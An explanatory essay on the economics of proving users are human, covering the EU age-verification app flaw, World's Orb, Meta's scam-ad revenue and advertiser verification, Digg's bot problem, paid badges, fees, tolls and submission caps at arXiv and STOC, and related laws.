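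In April 2026, the European Union published the code for its age-verification app, which lets people prove their age with a passport or identity card, and announced that the app was ready for deployment. Within hours, security consultant Paul Moore got past its protections in under two minutes, signumgc reports. The app kept the user's PIN in an editable file on the phone, and a true-or-false setting in the same file controlled the face or fingerprint check.

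Moore's trick requires access to the phone, so it is a modest danger to people who keep their phones with them. But it makes lending or selling a credential very convenient, because the owner can turn off the one check that ties the credential to them. The EU can fix both flaws, but the episode shows that where a phone stores its check matters as much as the document behind it.

Passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on a device, have spread further than any of these because Apple and Google built them into their systems. But passkeys, like device attestation, verify a device rather than a unique person, so they compete with World only for secure logins.

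### Fines, bans and a smaller map

World has met resistance from regulators in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea, according to Biometric Update. Kenya banned it over privacy and financial concerns. South Korea fined it $830,000 for allegedly breaking the country's privacy law, HRKatha reports. Several European countries restricted it temporarily, and Orbs have since appeared in shopping centres in Germany and Britain.

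The South Korean fine was about 1.6% of what World raised from investors in July, so it can't have hurt the company much. A ban does more damage because it ends enrolment. When World was paying members roughly $50 in tokens, it had a strong incentive to recruit where that sum was large relative to local wages, and regulators there had reason to ask how freely people on low wages had agreed to the scan.

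World's replies deal mostly with data. Trevor Traina, the chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, told Birchall that misconceptions spread because the company explained its safeguards badly at first. He also repeated that the Orb keeps no pictures, and Sada told *Fortune* that everything is open source and auditable. These answers concern whether someone could steal or misuse the images, not the financial objection to the offer that brought people to the Orb.

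The new business plan partly removes that objection because Tools for Humanity intends to shrink in most of its markets and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Two of those countries have taken action against the company, so past trouble with regulators hasn't kept it out of rich markets. The plan no longer mentions a universal basic income paid in Worldcoin, which the founders once promoted as a use for the identity system.

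Recruiting in rich countries should make new credentials more expensive to borrow. But most existing members live outside the places where World is now investing, and recovering a lost credential requires an Orb. If the nearest Orb site closes, a member who loses a credential in a market that World is leaving will still be on the list of verified people but may have no practical way to regain access.

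## Do platforms gain from verifying humans?

World wants apps to pay for proof that their users are human, but the fee may cost an app less than the users it loses by checking them. Some of those users will be real people who were spending money there.

Suppose the freelance site has 900 honest sellers and 100 fake ones, and each brings in $10 a month in commission. A new identity check removes 90 of the fakes, and 45 honest sellers leave because they dislike the check or can't pass it. The site loses 135 accounts and $1,350 a month. To make that up, the 865 remaining sellers must bring in 15.6% more each, which will happen only if buyers notice the improvement and spend more.

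If each fake seller cost buyers $100 a month, the check saves buyers $9,000, but the site collects none of it. A site that counts only its own income will therefore turn down checks that save buyers several times what they cost.

Fake accounts can also help a site directly, because they inflate the membership figures it shows to investors and advertisers. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, doubt that this can last on sites funded by advertising. They argue that views and clicks are "instantly devalued" once bots generate them. "Instantly" is too strong, since advertisers have bought partly fake views for more than a decade.

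### Meta's income from scam advertising

The best evidence of how a large platform handles this choice comes from Meta's internal documents, which Reuters began reporting on in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the prize-winning articles. In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Within a narrower category, adverts with clear signs of fraud, users saw an estimated 15 billion a day. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these, or roughly $1.28 per thousand views.

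Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but he declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. His objection concerns the $16 billion, but the $7 billion alone is about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

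Meta often suspected these advertisers. Its systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability reaches 95%. Below that, a likely scammer can stay but has to pay more to win an ad auction, which Meta calls a "penalty bid".

Suppose a shop bids $10 for a thousand views. A fraudster who outbids the shop would normally pay just over $10, but a 50% penalty raises that to about $15. A fraudster who makes $12 from a thousand views drops out, and the shop gets the space. One who makes $30 still buys it, and Meta collects about $5 more. The penalty therefore removes the scams that take the least from their audience and keeps those that take the most. Honest advertisers whom the system misjudges also pay it.

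Penalty bids are close to the opposite of an authenticity premium. Meta charges likely scammers more for ads and keeps the money, while their victims get nothing. But Stone said tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which doesn't fit the accusation that Meta designed the bids to profit from fraud. Meta presumably lost less revenue this way than it would have by banning every advertiser it thought 80% likely to be a scammer.

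According to other documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million, including revenue from honest adverts it blocked by mistake. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it did work as a limit, the team could remove at most about 1.5% of the revenue that staff had attributed to scams and banned goods.

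Meta could reduce banned adverts faster when it wanted to. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut their share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not ordered Meta to disband it.

In 2022, Meta staff concentrated on scams that impersonated celebrities and big brands, since these risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. Victims of other scams had less influence, because most paid Meta nothing and kept using its products. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) describes an internal memo about users who distrusted the company yet kept logging in. Meanwhile, Meta's quarterly advertising revenue had risen 27% to $59.36 billion.

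### The price of checking every advertiser

An advertiser on Facebook needs little more than a user account, a name and a date of birth. Anyone Meta bans can sign up again, so an advertiser's account is a pseudonym that is easy to replace. The obvious remedy is to check the identity of everyone who buys an advert. Google began doing this in 2020 and says it has now verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

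Carrier Management (2025), republishing a Reuters report, gives an internal Meta estimate of about $2 billion for verifying all its advertisers. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 each. Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion in 2024, by turning unverified advertisers away. By comparison, it expected fines of up to $1 billion and was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. According to the documents, Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed that this was company policy and called verification "not a silver bullet".

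In Taiwan, the threat of fines gave Meta a stronger financial reason to verify advertisers. About 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's rules on deceptive adverts or banned products. In 2024 regulators ordered large platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam advert. At that rate, fines for 1,900 adverts would cancel out the $342 million. Meta's staff calculated that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and the company rushed to comply.

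Taiwan's government says that investment scam adverts then fell by 96% and impersonation by 94%. Those figures also reflect the government's own AI system for scanning adverts and a portal where citizens report fraud. Meta's tests give a better idea of the immediate effect of verification alone. Scam adverts fell by as much as 29% in the places that required it.

Many of the blocked adverts then appeared in other countries. Advertisers usually choose several countries at once, and when they could no longer reach Taiwan, Meta's system showed their adverts more often in the rest. That recovered much of the lost revenue and, according to one document, moved the harm too. When a country requires verification, some of the harm its residents avoid therefore falls on people in countries that don't.

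Verification also fails to stop some bad advertisers. Verified advertisers still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones. In China, Meta found that half of the advertising from newly verified agencies broke its rules. Consultants hired by Meta reported that advertisers used AI to forge documents in case anyone asked for them. Horwitz tested the system by buying access to advertising accounts through resellers, for a signup fee of $30 or less plus commission. His adverts offered a return of 10% a week, and more than 20,000 people saw them. Meta's system blocked him from advertising only in Taiwan and Singapore.

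Meta has been moving towards verification anyway. Verified advertisers supplied 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024 and 70% by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said half of its advertisers were verified, and the company aims for 90%, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). The share of advertisers is lower than the share of revenue, probably because large companies were verified first. Small, new accounts matter most. In 2022 Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products.

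### Digg and its voters

Meta can sell adverts while some of its users and customers are fake, but the news-sharing site Digg could not run its business that way, because its members' votes on links decide what everyone sees. Founder Kevin Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought back Digg, which was popular in the 2000s, and relaunched it in January 2026. Digg laid off most of its staff in March.

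Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026). He wrote that Digg had expected bots, but not their number, skill or speed. A longer extract that Chris Messina posted on Product Hunt, a site for new products, adds that spammers arrived within hours of the launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but "none of it was enough".

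Mezzell also said that the company had failed to find a product that could compete with established platforms, a reason The Star's *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) lists first. The two problems are hard to separate. A new site is cheap to flood with bots because it has few real members, and the bots keep real members away. If fifty votes put a link on the front page, an operator needs only fifty accounts, at a few cents each. On a site where it takes five thousand votes, the operator has to spend a hundred times as much.

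Digg was also more attractive to spammers than its size suggested. Google still treated links from Digg's old address as a sign of quality, so a spammer could gain from a post there even if nobody on Digg read it. Digg had a strong incentive to remove fakes, because its product depended on trusted votes, but it lacked the means.

### Badges, entry fees and deposits

Platforms that do act have several tools, and the best known is the paid badge. Twitter, now X, began selling its blue check mark for $8 a month in November 2022. Within days, someone bought one for an account posing as the drugmaker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The badge had previously meant that Twitter had confirmed the account holder's identity, and many readers still took it that way.

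In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for "deceptive verification design", according to PPC Land's *EU catches Meta letting under-13s slip through on Instagram and Facebook*. The Commission objected that anyone could pay for verified status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account.

A badge that shows only that an account has paid can still deter some fakes. A ready-made X account costs about 1.3 euro cents, so a badge at $8 a month makes a fake several hundred times more expensive. At the 2022 price of 0.1 cents a like, an account would have to sell about 7,000 likes a month to pay for its badge. But the freelance operator could buy badges for all forty profiles for $320 a month, which the income from three covers would pay for.

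Meta's badge establishes more because Meta Verified requires an identity document. The subscription, which also includes customer support, started in 2023 at $11.99 a month on the web, and the business version costs up to $349.99 a month. Neither company's badge shows that a person wrote a particular post.

Platforms that sell proof of authenticity also have a conflict of interest, because they earn more while that proof is scarce. Checking an advertiser's identity costs a platform around $20, and Meta sells a package that includes such a check for up to 200 times as much. Managers at Meta worried that sales of its business badge would fall sharply if the company verified every advertiser.

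A platform can charge every new user an entry fee. MetaFilter, a discussion site, introduced a $5 charge for new members in 2004. In October 2023 X tried charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, which it said was meant to reduce spam and bots. A dollar is more than most phone verifications cost, but needing a payment card may have been the greater obstacle for someone running thousands of accounts. It was also an obstacle for people without cards.

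Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect platforms to go further, and suggest in *The Coasean Singularity* that social media sites may require payment for each post. An advantage of charging per post is that the site doesn't have to know who anybody is. If each application on the freelance site costs 50 cents, two hundred applications cost $100 whether they come from one account or forty.

Some platforms take a returnable deposit instead, like the flat inspector's stake. Since 2017 Valve, which runs the Steam games store, has charged developers $100 for each game and returned the money once the game earns $1,000. But the number of games released each year more than doubled by 2024, so $100 was evidently not much of a barrier. The refund also depends on sales rather than honesty, so a developer whose genuine game earns $800 loses the deposit.

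### Checking suspects and charging machines

Reddit depends on votes as Digg did, but it wants to keep its members anonymous and checks only accounts that look automated. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts on a site are bots, and its filter flags 70 of them along with 18 of the 900 people. The site then challenges 88 accounts, about four-fifths of them bots. A check on everyone at sign-up would challenge all 900 people instead of 18.

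The approach depends on how well the filter detects bots. If bots learn to behave more like people and the filter flags only 20 of them, the other 80 go unchallenged, and nearly half of the accounts it challenges belong to people. The filter is also more likely to mistake people for bots if they read with accessibility software, post at odd hours or hide their location for safety.

A toll takes the opposite approach and charges the software. Shahidi and colleagues point to Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, introduced in July 2025, which lets a website set a price for each page request and refuse crawlers that don't pay. They link the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued that people should pay for the costs they impose on others. In Hasan's model, a toll is a publisher's best option.

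A site can charge a toll only to machines it recognises. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that capable agents can imitate human browsing or run on their owner's own device, and such agents pay nothing. Tolls therefore fall on crawlers that identify themselves, much as advertising filters remove bots that do the same. They raise money from large AI companies with reputations to protect, but do little about an operator who runs forty profiles.

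Platforms may also be too eager to exclude some software. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shop's own agent can steer customers towards products that suit the shop, while an outside agent can compare prices at rival shops. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops on Amazon for its users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Amazon may be right about the disguise, but it also has its own shopping assistant to protect, and a rule against bots can keep out competitors as well as fraud.

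### Why research venues chose caps

Unlike fees and tolls, a cap limits how much each person can send without charging them. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where scientists post papers before formal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", according to its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI.

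Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported. That was 4.4% more than the month before, faster than the growth of about 2.9% a month that would double submissions in two years. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the cap held the total down, but the cap is loose. If 21,076 people submitted two papers each, they could account for the whole October total. Most papers have several authors, so a team of five who take turns submitting can post ten a month.

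For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five papers, makes submissions public under the authors' names, and requires a video of an author explaining each one. Authors may use AI. The organisers write in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that it has become much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. By November 2026 the public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences.

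The video requirement is a signal in Spence's sense, since an author who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to learn it first. It may stop being a signal, because an author can read out a script written by an AI model, and viewers of a recording can't ask questions as they could at a live talk. Public names act as a bond, because a researcher whose name is on five empty papers loses standing with the people who will decide on their next job.

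Neither venue chose to charge, although a fee would have been simpler to enforce. One reason is that the fee would have to be high to deter careless authors. A paper at STOC can help win a job worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a $50 fee would hardly discourage a careless author with a salary, but it could stop a student in a poor country. A venue that depends on submission fees also has little reason to want fewer submissions. Meta's penalty bids have the same weakness, because Meta earns money from the behaviour it is trying to discourage.

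A cap, like the limits on job sites, does little where one person can open many accounts. Researchers can be capped because they publish under their own names and gain little from a record under an invented one. Elsewhere, a cap creates demand for proof of personhood, whereas a charge per post partly removes the need for it.

| Tool | What a cheat has to pay for | What the site must be able to tell | Who is most likely to be shut out |
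|---|---|---|---|
| Paid badge | A subscription for every account | Whether the payment cleared, and in Meta's case who paid | People with little money or no identity document |
| Entry fee | One payment per account | Whether the payment cleared | People without a bank card |
| Charge per post | Every post, from any account | Whether the payment cleared | Honest people who post a lot and earn little |
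| Deposit | Cash tied up until the site is satisfied | Whether the seller behaved, or at least sold something | People without savings |
| Check on suspicion | A convincing human for each flagged account | Which accounts look automated | People who behave unusually |
| Toll on agents | Each page the agent requests | Which visitors are software | Small AI developers and researchers |
| Cap | More accounts or more willing co-authors | Which accounts belong to the same person | Honest people who produce a lot |

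### Matching people without applications

All of these tools try to limit messages that are easy to send. Shahidi and colleagues point out that congestion, such as the flood of job applications, arises even if everyone is honest. They expect platforms to make such messages hard to send again or find other proof that a human made the content.

They also see a way for AI agents to reduce the congestion, by making practical some market designs that used to require too much of people. One is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Every job seeker ranks the jobs, and every employer ranks the job seekers. The procedure first puts each seeker forward for their favourite job. Each employer provisionally keeps its best candidate and rejects the others, who move on to their next choice. An employer may drop a provisional candidate when a better one arrives. The process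 ends when every seeker either has a provisional place or has run out of choices.

Job seekers can't do better by misreporting their preferences, and they gain nothing by applying to a thousand jobs, because each person ends up with one. But people can't rank thousands of vacancies. In a study that Shahidi and colleagues cite, online workers described in their own words the kind of tasks they liked, and an AI model used those descriptions to rank many tasks. Its rankings were more accurate than the workers' own rankings of fewer tasks.

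That is encouraging, but it concerns small paid tasks and what workers want, not whether they can do the work. Employers would still have to rank applicants using claims that AI has made easier to fake. The match also works only if each person enters once, because an operator with forty profiles could take forty jobs.

Shahidi and colleagues consider a login requirement an imperfect safeguard against this, and say a proof of personhood such as World's would need mass adoption to be transformative.

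### What the law requires

Most laws against fakery apply to whoever does the faking and impose fewer duties on platforms. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and from buying fake followers to exaggerate their influence. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. In December 2025 the commission sent warning letters to ten companies. A site that only hosts other people's fake reviews doesn't break the ban.

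Since May 2022, EU law has required businesses that display reviews to say whether and how they make sure the reviews come from real customers. They may not claim that reviews are from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. A site that doesn't check can comply by saying so.

Both jurisdictions also require marketplaces to identify their sellers. The American INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, covers anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods totaling $5,000 or more in a year. An operator can stay below that threshold by spreading sales over several accounts if the marketplace doesn't link them. The act doesn't cover services, so it wouldn't apply to the forty illustrators. The EU's Digital Services Act has no sales threshold, but it exempts small marketplaces.

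Rules on undisclosed bots are narrower. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote, but it places no duty on platforms. The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its disclosure rules. AI systems that talk to people must make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. Makers of AI image and text generators must mark their output, though in 2025 the Commission proposed giving existing generators longer to do so. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

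Buyers may pay less for work they know involved AI, so a labelling law without enforcement can widen the advantage of sellers who lie about using it.

In the most forceful recent action, the European Commission preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam adverts. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of such adverts received billions of views in the EU. The Commission says that Meta failed to detect fake accounts created to post them in bulk, and suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Meta can still respond before any decision.

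European consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspect adverts to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026, and the platforms removed 27% of them, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*.

Regulators also have to measure results in a way the platform can't control. When Japanese officials judged Meta by searching its public library of adverts, Meta's staff found out which terms they used, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. Stone said this wasn't misleading because it removed the adverts from Meta's platforms as well. But scams that used other words were more likely to stay up.

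If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost up to 4.8% of its revenue each year. Even the maximum fine, paid once, would cost less than two years of verification at that rate. But the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if a company ignores its decision, and verifying advertisers in the EU alone would put only Meta's European revenue at risk. Meta would therefore do better to verify its European advertisers, and some of the scams would probably move to other countries, as they did from Taiwan.
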